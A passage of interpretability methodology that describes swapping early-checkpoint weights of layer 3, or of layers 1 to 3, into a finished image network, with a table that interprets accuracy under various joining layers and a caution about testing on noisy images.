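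One way to test the layer's function is to put only layer 3's early weights into the finished network, as in Zhang and colleagues' resets. This tests whether layer 3 had finished learning by that point. If accuracy holds with the weights from 20% of the way through training but not with those from step 0, layer 3 had already learned what it needed to by the 20% mark. If accuracy holds with both, layer 3 did settle, but only because the rest of the network can do without its training. If accuracy falls with the 20% weights, either layer 3 had more to learn or the other layers later adapted to changes in it.

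However, the claim is about layer 3's representation, which also depends on layers 1 and 2. To test it, the researcher moves layers 1 to 3 together from the early checkpoint into the finished network. If accuracy falls, the researcher can add a joining layer to help find out why.

| Least help needed to keep accuracy | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
| No joining layer | The finished network can use the early representation as it is, so the claim holds for this task |
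| A rotation fitted to the activations | The early representation had the right geometry, but its features later moved between neurons |
| An unrestricted linear map fitted to the activations | The information was there, but the strengths of the directions changed later |
| A joining layer trained on the task | The joining layer may be doing the work, so the untrained control decides |
| Nothing tried is enough | Layer 3 probably lacked something the task needs, despite its CKA of 0.95 |

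These outcomes depend on the images used to measure accuracy. As with the BERT models on HANS, a finished network with an early layer 3 swapped in may do well on ordinary photographs but fail on blurred or noisy ones, so the swap is worth testing on both.
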